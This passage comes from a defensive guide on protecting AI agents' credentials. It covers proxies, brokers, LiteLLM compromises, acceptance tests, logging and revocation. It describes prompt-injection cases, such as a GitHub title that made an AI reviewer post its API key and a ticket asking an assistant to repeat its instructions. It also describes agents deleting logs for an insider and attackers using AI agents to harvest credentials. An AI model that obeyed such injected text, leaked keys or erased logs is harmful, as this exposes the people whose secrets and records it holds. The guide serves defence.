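| Propagation | Software copies the secret | The model provider receives the key with every prompt, and the retailer's logs save it |
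| Trigger | An attack or an ordinary error makes the model disclose or misuse the secret | A ticket asks the assistant to repeat its instructions |
| Execution | Somebody uses the permissions that come with the secret | A stranger looks up other customers' deliveries |
| Persistence | The secret keeps working outside the agent | The stranger still has access after the retailer shuts the assistant down |

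A vault protects the stored secret but not copies of it. If the agent never receives the secret, the first two stages can't happen in the agent, and a trigger can't make the agent disclose it. An attacker could still misuse the agent's permissions.

Developers often put secrets in the instruction files they write for coding agents. Radware's *The New .env* reports on a scan of these files in public repositories. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so the developer had apparently written it down only for the agent.

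Coding agents also make copies of secrets that their users may not notice. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes how secrets can end up in the local settings file where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records what a developer has told it not to ask about again. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in old versions, shared settings and saved chat transcripts.

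Agents can also send copies of credentials off the computer. According to Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents*, a researcher found xAI's agent Grok Build uploading whole Git repositories to cloud storage. A test key and a database password from a `.env` file appeared unaltered in the traffic.

Strangers sometimes use secrets that people have sent to AI services. The security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment by the security firm Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent widely used services about two million prompts containing traceable links and test credentials. Third parties later opened some of the links and used AWS credentials from the prompts. Two million is the number of prompts sent, so it doesn't show what share of the secrets leaked.

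A single line of text can make an agent leak its credentials. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues put an instruction in the title of a proposed code change on GitHub. Anthropic's automated security reviewer then posted its own API key in a public comment. The same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

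### The missing configuration file

An agent can also leak credentials without being attacked. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the variables on the computer instead, exposing live credentials that included production passwords and tokens for HR systems. The assistant had also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions.

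The leak followed the first three stages of the chain. Somebody had left production credentials where the assistant could read them, the assistant copied them into its working context, and an ordinary error exposed them. Because the passwords still worked, anyone who saw them could have carried out the last two stages.

The account probably originated with the security company NordLayer. TechRadar tagged its 22 November 2026 article with NordLayer and the company's product AI Scout. AI Scout lets companies monitor the AI tools, prompts and agents their employees use (Udinmwen, October 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*), so NordLayer benefits from stories like this one. The incident shows how a leak can happen, but not how common such leaks are.

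Two changes would have prevented this incident. A review tool should stop with an error when its configuration is missing, and a computer where an agent reviews code shouldn't hold production passwords.

### How a credential-injecting proxy works

The support assistant still has to use the parcel-tracking service, which accepts only a fixed key. The retailer can give that key to a *credential-injecting proxy*, a trusted component that adds the credential to the agent's outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. An administrator first defines a *connector*, a named connection to one outside service:

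```
connector:    parcel-tracking
caller:       production/support-assistant
destination:  https://api.parcels.example
allow:        GET /v1/parcels/{number}
secret:       parcel-key
send as:      header X-Api-Key
redirects:    refuse
```

When a customer asks about a parcel, the assistant sends the proxy a request that names the connector and contains no key:

```
{
  "connector": "parcel-tracking",
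  "method": "GET",
  "path": "/v1/parcels/PX-48213"
}
```

The proxy then handles the request in six steps:

1. It checks the assistant's workload identity and whether that identity may use this connector.
2. It compares the method and path with the connector's rules. It would refuse a request to cancel a parcel, for example.
3. It fetches the key from the vault and adds it to the request.
4. It sends the request to the connector's fixed destination. If the parcel service replies with a redirect, the proxy doesn't follow it, because that could send the key to another server.
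5. It removes any copy of the key from the response, in case the service repeats the request in an error message.
6. It logs the caller, the connector and its decision, but not the key, and returns the response to the assistant.

Ordinary code has to do all of this, since a prompt could cause a model to ignore a rule. Kenney and colleagues also recommend checking the volume of data and whether the user is entitled to it. Removing the key from responses is only a secondary safeguard, because a search for the exact key would miss an encoded copy.

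The retailer has to make three other changes for the proxy to work. An administrator must change the vault policy so that the proxy, instead of the assistant, can read the parcel key. The retailer should also replace the key, because old copies may remain in the assistant's logs or settings. The assistant must not be able to edit the connector, or an attacker could change the destination and have the proxy send the key there.

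An attacker who controls the assistant can still make any request the connector allows. With the rule above, the attacker could try one parcel number after another. A limit on requests per minute would slow this down, and the proxy could allow only parcel numbers that belong to the customer who wrote the ticket.

### Tool containers and single-action brokers

A proxy works well for web services that accept a key with each request, but less well for a tool that keeps a database connection open or runs its own program. The retailer could run such a tool in a separate container and give the secret only to that container. The agent would send the container a structured request, such as "look up order 7731", and receive the result.

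Benkovich and Valkov use this design in their agent platform, Agyn. Each tool server runs in its own container beside the agent's, with separate files and processes, and the platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it. A compromised tool server therefore can't read the files of the agent or the other tools.

A fixed key in the tool container stays separate from the agent, but containers in the same pod can still share cloud permissions. A tool that needs cloud permissions the agent shouldn't have should therefore run in its own pod.

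Some agents make changes that are rare and serious, such as opening a port in a firewall. For these, a broker can create a credential after somebody or something has approved one particular action. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, give the example of an agent that wants to open port 443 to a range of internal addresses:

1. The agent proposes the change, with the exact firewall, port and addresses.
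2. A separate system checks the proposal against company policy and signs an approval.
3. The agent sends the approval to the broker with its request.
4. The broker checks the signature, that the request matches the approval, and that nobody has used or revoked it. It also checks that the firewall hasn't changed since the approval.
5. The broker creates a short-lived credential, makes the change and records the result.

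The broker accepts each approval only once. If it crashes and can't prove that it made no change, it treats the approval as used, and the agent has to request a new one.

A credential issued for an approved action can permit more than that action. AWS issues such credentials for at least 900 seconds, and its policies may be able to restrict one to adding rules to a particular firewall, but not to a particular port. He and Yu therefore send the request through a proxy that checks the port and addresses. On Kubernetes, their prototype requests tokens that last 60 seconds. Kubernetes normally sets a minimum of ten minutes, so a builder should check when the returned token expires.

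The design also depends on the firewall accepting changes only from the broker and separately controlled emergency accounts. If the agent's account can still edit the firewall, the agent can bypass every check.

| | Credential-injecting proxy | Separate tool container | Single-action broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credential is | In the proxy | In the tool's container | In the broker, for a short time |
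| What a hijacked agent can do | Make any request the connector allows | Use any function the tool offers | Carry out actions that have been approved |
| Best use | Web services with fixed keys | Databases and tools with their own software | Rare changes with serious consequences |
| Main weakness | One component may hold many keys | Every tool needs its own checks | Every target must refuse other callers |

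The retailer could use a proxy for the parcel key and the ticket token, and a tool container for the order database. The support assistant makes no changes that would justify a single-action broker.

### What the Corvic evaluation tested

Corvic AI sells a credential-injecting system called Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company, tested it in two experiments. They ran code in the sandbox where Corvic's agents run theirs, and looked for the credential as an attacker might. Before each of 16 probes, they wrote down what a secure system should do. All 16 had the expected result:

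| Domain | Probes | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Host-bound injection | 5 | The vault adds the credential only for the connector's own host |
| Process environment | 2 | No credential in environment variables |
| File system | 2 | No credential in the usual files and folders |
| Other destinations | 2 | Unrelated services don't receive the credential |
| Visibility to the caller | 2 | The calling code can't see the credential |
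| Cloud metadata | 2 | The code can't get a cloud token from a metadata server |
| Authorised use | 1 | A permitted request works |

One experiment used a connector to GitHub. Code that contained no key requested the identity of the signed-in user from GitHub and received it. The code then called services that repeat whatever they receive, and none of them returned a credential. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there in a form that OpenAI recognised. The successful GitHub request served as a control, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have passed these tests for leaks.

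The other experiment used a connector to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED expects its key in the request's address, but the connector's configuration put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. The mistake exposed no credential, but it kept the connector from working. A company that moves its keys to such a system should test every connector with a real request before removing the old key.

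The perfect score excludes that failure. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, but they counted the successful GitHub request among the 16 passes. They acknowledge that so few hand-picked probes can't give a failure rate. They also didn't test redirects, a hijacked destination or the renewal of OAuth tokens, and their search for credentials could miss unfamiliar formats. The sandboxed code didn't find the key in the places it searched, but the experiments didn't measure how often a prompt injection could make an agent misuse a connector.

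The researchers calculated each accompanying risk score by multiplying their own ratings for likelihood and impact, both from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, and the score for reuse of a long-lived token falls from 20 to 8. The score for excessive permissions falls from 20 to 15. If impact stays at 5, this is the smallest possible reduction, a one-point drop in likelihood from 4 to 3.

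That score barely improves because the vault doesn't change what a key permits. If the parcel key can also cancel deliveries, the connector's rule can stop the assistant from cancelling one, but not someone who steals the key from the proxy. The retailer should also ask the parcel service for a read-only key.

### When a gateway holds every key

The main objection to these systems is that they gather a company's keys in one place. This applies particularly to *LLM gateways*, which pass requests from a company's applications to several model providers. Penligent, a security vendor, explains that a gateway holds the provider keys and gives applications *virtual keys*, which work only at the gateway. It can also enforce a budget for each virtual key. An attacker who takes over the gateway may get the company's keys for every provider.

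Suppose each of the retailer's ten artifacts has two provider keys of its own, and attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any given artifact in a year. The expected number of stolen keys is 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4 a year. If the retailer moves all 20 keys to a gateway that attackers have a 1% chance of taking over, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The gateway reduces the average number of stolen keys as long as it is harder to take over than a typical artifact, but a single break-in at the gateway exposes all 20 keys instead of two.

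#### The package compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, also available as a Python library. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Both versions were available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC on 24 March until PyPI quarantined them.

The malicious code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and SSH keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but didn't belong to it. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, reports that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

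Some victims may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other AI software installs it automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it installs only pinned versions of its dependencies. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who installed and ran a malicious version to assume that every credential available to LiteLLM has leaked, and to replace them all.

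Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system automatically installed a compromised version of the security scanner Trivy. All build steps shared one environment, and its environment variables included permanent credentials for publishing new releases. The two executives currently believe that the attackers obtained these credentials when the compromised Trivy ran there. LiteLLM has since begun separating the build steps and replacing the permanent credentials with short-lived ones.

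#### The database flaw of April 2026

A month later, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the gateway itself. An application sends its virtual key with each request, and the gateway looks the key up in its database. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, explains that the gateway put the key sent by the caller directly into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. An attacker without a valid key could send a specially written one to read the database and possibly change it. The advisory warns that this could give access to the credentials the gateway manages, and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

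The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and LiteLLM fixed it in 1.83.7. The affected versions include 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe after the March attack, and 1.83.0, the clean version it released afterwards. A company that had followed the March advice had to upgrade again.

Dholakia and Jaffer say in *Security Update* that the practical damage depended on whether outsiders could reach the gateway, what its database account could do and what the database contained. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security firm Sysdig, which saw attempts to use the flaw about 36 hours after its publication. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for action.

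#### Ways to limit the damage

A company that needs a gateway can reduce what one break-in exposes. It can run separate gateways for production and demos, replace stored provider keys with federation, and give each application a narrow virtual key. These measures would have helped in different ways against the two LiteLLM attacks:

| Measure | Malicious package inside the gateway | Outsider reading the gateway's database |
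|---|---|---|
| Separate gateways | Protects a gateway that hasn't installed the package | Protects a gateway that the outsider can't reach |
| Federated access to providers | Leaves no permanent provider key to steal, but the malware can copy tokens | Leaves no provider key in the database |
| Narrow virtual keys | Doesn't protect the gateway's own credentials | Limits what a stolen virtual key can do |

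Separate gateways limit the largest single loss but not necessarily the average loss. If the retailer puts ten keys in each of two gateways, and each gateway has a 1% chance of takeover a year, the expected loss is 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 keys a year, the same as with one gateway holding all twenty. Two gateways that run the same software also have the same flaws. The split therefore works best if only the demo gateway accepts connections from outside the retailer's network and the two install updates at different times.

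If a gateway had used federation, the April attackers would have found no provider keys in its database. But the March malware looked for Kubernetes tokens, which an attacker could exchange for access to a model until the tokens expired. Federation also requires support from both the gateway software and the provider.

A narrow virtual key is limited to one application and a short list of models, and it has a budget and an expiry date. The sales demo's key could allow one small model and $20 of use, and expire after a week. But an attacker who can change the gateway's database might be able to raise that budget, so the retailer should also set a hard limit at the provider.

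The retailer doesn't need an LLM gateway for the support assistant, which uses one model from one provider and can sign in through federation. A gateway would add a component to protect and wouldn't eliminate any stored keys. It becomes more useful when many applications call several providers, some of which accept only permanent keys.

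## Testing the setup, watching it and cutting off access

The retailer's separate accounts, narrow policies and proxy can all fail without anyone noticing. An old API key left in a container can override federation, and an outdated setting can leave an agent with access to every tool. The retailer should try the forbidden actions itself, keep records that would expose an intruder, and practise disabling an identity.

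### Acceptance tests

An *acceptance test* is a check that a system must pass, with a result agreed in advance, before it goes into use. These tests should run inside the assistant's own container and under its service account, because an administrator's laptop has different permissions. If a proxy or tool container makes a request for the assistant, the test for that request should run in that proxy or container.

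A script should make the test requests rather than the model. If the model declines to read a forbidden table, the test doesn't show whether the database would have blocked the request.

| Forbidden request | Expected result | Matching request that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Read a row of the `payments` table | Permission denied | Read a row of `orders` |
| Get a model token for the `demos` workspace | Refused | Get one for `production` and send a short prompt |
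| Fetch the forecasting job's secret from the vault | Refused | Fetch a secret the assistant may read |
| Get a cloud token for the forecasting job's account | Refused | Get one for the assistant's own account |
| Open the metadata address, 169.254.169.254 | No connection | Open a permitted address with the same command |

If a proxy holds all the assistant's keys, the retailer can store a harmless string in the vault for the third test. Some platforms deliver a workload's own token through the metadata address, and there the last test should return a token that belongs to `support-assistant`, not to the machine.

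The database tests take three commands:

```
SELECT 1 FROM orders LIMIT 1;
SELECT 1 FROM payments LIMIT 1;
UPDATE orders SET status = status WHERE false;
```

The first should succeed, and the other two should return "permission denied". The third tests whether the assistant can write to `orders`, but its condition matches no rows, so it changes nothing even if somebody has granted write access by mistake.

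Each test of a forbidden request needs to be paired with a permitted request that succeeds, because requests also fail when the system is broken. If the container has lost its network connection or the token has expired, all five forbidden requests fail, and a test that counts only failures passes. Corvic's researchers guarded against this by including a request to GitHub that succeeded.

If the matching allowed request succeeds, the assistant's connection and credential work, but the forbidden target may still not exist, since a misspelled table name also produces an error. An account allowed to read `payments` should therefore run the same command and get a row. The script should also check the error message, because a timeout doesn't prove that a policy blocked the request.

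In another test, a developer repeats the original mistake by copying the assistant's code and configuration file into the `demo` namespace and starting the copy. The copy should be able to read the made-up order table but not `orders`.

The retailer should run all the tests after every change to a policy or container, and once a day in case somebody has widened a permission by hand.

### Records that connect an action to a task

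An investigator should be able to pick any query in the database log and find out which artifact made it, for which user and during which task. The retailer's software can give each ticket a task number and take the customer's number from the login. The order tool then records each request:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T12:05:31Z",
  "artifact": "production/support-assistant",
  "instance": "support-assistant-7c9f-x2k4",
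  "user": "customer-20417",
  "task": "ticket-88213",
  "action": "orders.read",
  "resource": "customer-20417",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "database_login": "v-support-x2k4-9f31"
}
```

The software, not the model, must supply the user and the task. The last field, the temporary user name that the vault created for this copy of the assistant, links the record to the database's own log. For model calls, the software can save the provider's request number in the same way. The records should include refusals and changes to permissions, but never a password or token.

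A hijacked assistant could omit or falsify its own records, so the investigator also needs the logs kept by the database, the vault, the proxy and the model provider. The assistant must not be able to change those logs.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) gives an example in which a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The Directorate wrote the guidance with cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

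The retailer also has to decide how long to keep its logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident response unit, puts the median time attackers go undetected at 14 days, up from 11. About half go undetected for longer, and a 30-day log can lose the start of such an attack. A year is a safer choice for records as small as the one above. Full prompts take more space and contain customers' letters, so they need a separate store with fewer readers and a shorter retention period.

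### Signs of theft or misuse

| Signal | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A request from a new address or country | Somebody is using a stolen token | The retailer has moved a server |
| The first call to a new model | A thief wants a more capable model | A developer has upgraded the assistant |
| Spending far above normal for the hour | A thief is using or reselling access | A sale has brought in more tickets |
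| The first use of a permission | An intruder is exploring | A yearly job has started |
| Several refusals in a row | An intruder is testing what the account can reach | A new version has a fault |
| Model calls that match no ticket | Somebody is using the credential outside the assistant | Some records are missing |

Alerting on the first use of a permission is useful for the support assistant but would produce many false alarms for a general coding assistant.

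*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intrusion that would have set off several of these alerts. The attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud, then turned on AI services, started new machines and requested a higher limit on graphics processors, none of which an account for a build job would normally do.

Comparing the provider's records with the retailer's can reveal theft that a spending alert misses. Suppose each ticket needs two model calls and the assistant answers 2,000 tickets in a day, which makes 4,000 calls. If the provider counts 4,600, then 600 calls don't match any ticket. An alert set at twice the normal spending would not go off for that 15% increase.

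### Misuse that looks normal

A prompt injection may trigger none of these signals, because the assistant keeps using its own pod and model. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted agent's name, which delays detection.

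If ticket 88213 came from customer 20417 but the assistant read the orders of customer 31102, ordinary code can detect the mismatch in the request log and raise an alert. This only works if the log contains both the user and the resource. Having the database refuse the request is better, but the alert is useful where the database can't.

The retailer can also add a decoy, such as a made-up customer who isn't mentioned in any real ticket. Any attempt to read that customer's orders is suspicious. This works well for detecting someone who copies the whole table, but it won't detect someone who looks up one particular real customer.

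Some misuse involves only actions that the assistant's task allows. If a criminal takes over a customer's account and asks where that customer's parcel is, the assistant reads the correct record for that login. The assistant's logs look the same as they would for honest use, so the retailer has to rely on login security to prevent this misuse and on complaints to discover it.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

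On 8 September 2026, Google reported that a criminal had used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Riley (2026) writes in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. There the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions into a system that searched for weaknesses and collected credentials from other organisations. The agents fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator.

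The traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate, and blocking known criminal addresses would not have stopped it. Allowing connections only from the addresses that the retailer's own software uses would have stopped it, unless the attacker was already inside the retailer's network.

CyberInsider reports that the methods were not new, and that Google's researchers stressed how quickly and independently the agents carried them out. Google also found a separate attacker's server with a dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. An attacker with such a tool doesn't have to try keys by hand, so a stolen key may be in use long before its owner finds the leak.

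In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target, but within ten weeks it had. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that compares software before and after a security fix, finds the flaw, writes an attack and runs it with no human involved. The system leaves noisy traces, but these help a defender only if something reacts to them in time. Attacks of this kind are also cheap. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports that attackers using Artex, an open-source security testing tool, gained elevated privileges in less than three hours, and that some campaigns cost up to $1,500 in AI fees.

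John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A six-hour campaign can finish before anyone reads an overnight alert, so a company without night staff needs software that can take the first steps in responding by itself.

### Cutting off an identity

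Suppose an alert shows that somebody is using the support assistant's identity from outside the cluster. The retailer should take these steps in order:

1. **Stop the workload.** Kubernetes replaces a deleted pod automatically, so an administrator should set the number of copies to zero. This comes first because a hijacked assistant that is still running would receive every new token and key. If staff can save the container's memory within seconds, they should do so before it disappears.
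2. **Disable the identity.** The administrator disables the assistant's accounts at the cloud platform and the model provider, and its role in the vault. Nobody can then exchange a copied identity token for new access.
3. **Revoke live tokens.** Tokens issued earlier may still work. Revoking the assistant's vault tokens also ends the database logins created with them. On AWS, an administrator can deny every session of a role that began before a chosen time. Some services can't cancel a token, so staff should block the account at the resource or wait for the token to expire. They should also cancel any work the assistant has scheduled.
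4. **Rotate what it could read.** This means every secret within the identity's reach, even if the log shows no release. Routine rotation keeps the old key working until the new one is in use, but in an emergency the old key should go first, despite the outage.
5. **Review its actions.** The review should start at the earliest possible time of the break-in, not at the alert, and continue until the last token expired. Staff should look for anything that would let the attacker return, such as a new account or an altered build.

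An attacker may hold more than one identity. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case in which an attacker's AI agents set up several ways back in at once, including login keys, small cloud programs, cloud identities and build pipelines. Unit 42 recommends synchronised containment, which for the retailer means disabling all the affected identities together, because an attacker who loses one can use another to create a replacement.

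Before restarting the assistant, staff need to close the route the attacker used. After a prompt injection, that includes removing the hostile text from tickets and from any memory the agent keeps. The acceptance tests should then pass again.

### A shared key and a separate identity compared

The following timeline assumes that a thief copies a credential from the assistant. In one case, the credential is a permanent key shared by ten artifacts. In the other, the assistant has its own identity and the credential is a model token that lasts 30 minutes. The times are illustrative, are measured in minutes after the theft, and exclude the time it takes to find and repair the original weakness.

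| Event | Shared key | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|
| An alert reaches the person on call | 10 | 10 |
| That person knows which artifact to examine | 100, after checking ten for nine minutes each | 10, because the alert names it |
| The owners agree to an outage | 160, with ten artifacts to stop | 15, with one to stop |
| Staff disable the key or identity | 165 | 17 |
| The thief loses access | 165 | At most 47, when the last token expires |
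| Everything works again | 365, after updating ten artifacts for 20 minutes each | 57, after replacing two keys for 20 minutes each |

The separate identity shortens the thief's access by about two hours. One advantage of the shared key is that it stops working as soon as staff disable it, whereas a token may keep working until it expires.

Neither response would have been fast enough in Microsoft's case, where the AI agent was already extracting data after five minutes. Until somebody responds, only the credential's permissions limit the loss.

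If nobody reads the alert for seven hours, the thief has access for 585 minutes with the shared key and up to 467 minutes with the separate identity, both longer than the six-hour campaign. If software disables the separate identity one minute after the alert, the thief loses access by minute 41.

Automatic shutdown is easier to accept when each artifact has its own identity, because a false alarm then stops one artifact instead of ten. An attacker could still trigger false alarms to keep the assistant offline. The retailer can limit this by shutting down automatically only on strong evidence, such as a production token used from an unknown network, and sending weaker signals to a person.

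### How the setup compares with the Five Eyes guidance

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports most of this setup. It calls for giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, using short-lived credentials, and testing the procedures for containing a compromised agent. It also recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing any agent that isn't listed. The retailer's inventory can serve as the registry if somebody keeps it current.

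The agencies also want systems to check permission at every request. They describe a support-ticket agent that keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of its components uses those old decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's one-hour database logins have a milder form of this weakness. If an administrator removes the assistant's permission to request a login, an existing login still works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

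Two of the recommendations are stricter than the retailer's setup. The agencies want a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, which an ordinary bearer token doesn't provide. They also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The support assistant reads customers' purchases and letters, so under a strict reading it shouldn't have this job. If the retailer keeps using it, a named person should accept that risk in writing.

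The guidance contains well over a hundred recommendations, with no pass mark and little indication of which matter most. A company could adopt only the easy ones and still say it follows the guidance. An auditor should ask for results from the running system, since a written policy shows only what the company intended.

### Audit checklist

| What to check | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor |
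|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | A recent list of running artifacts and active accounts, taken from the platforms, with every difference from the inventory explained |
| Each artifact has its own identity and a current owner | The platform's record of which account each artifact uses, and confirmation from the owner |
| Permanent keys are exceptions | Key lists from the providers and the vault, with a reason, an owner and a replacement date for each key |
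| Permissions fit the job | The policy now in force, 90 days of usage records, and a dated review by somebody who knows the job |
| The identity can't borrow another's permissions | A list of every account it can impersonate or attach to a job, and a refused attempt to use one that isn't on the list |
| The acceptance tests pass | Dated output from the production container that shows each refusal beside its matching success |
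| The agent can't read its tools' keys | A search of its files and environment that finds a planted test string and no real secret |
| Staff can trace an action | Five database queries, chosen by the auditor, that staff connect to an artifact, a user and a task |
| The agent can't alter the logs | A refused attempt to delete a test record from the agent's account, and a successful one from an authorised account |
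| Spending limits stop requests | A refusal from the provider after a test workspace reached a very small limit |
| Alerts lead to action | The record of a test alert sent at night, with the time at which a person or program responded |
| Revocation works | The record of a drill in which a copied token worked beforehand, with the time of each step and the time at which every service refused the token |
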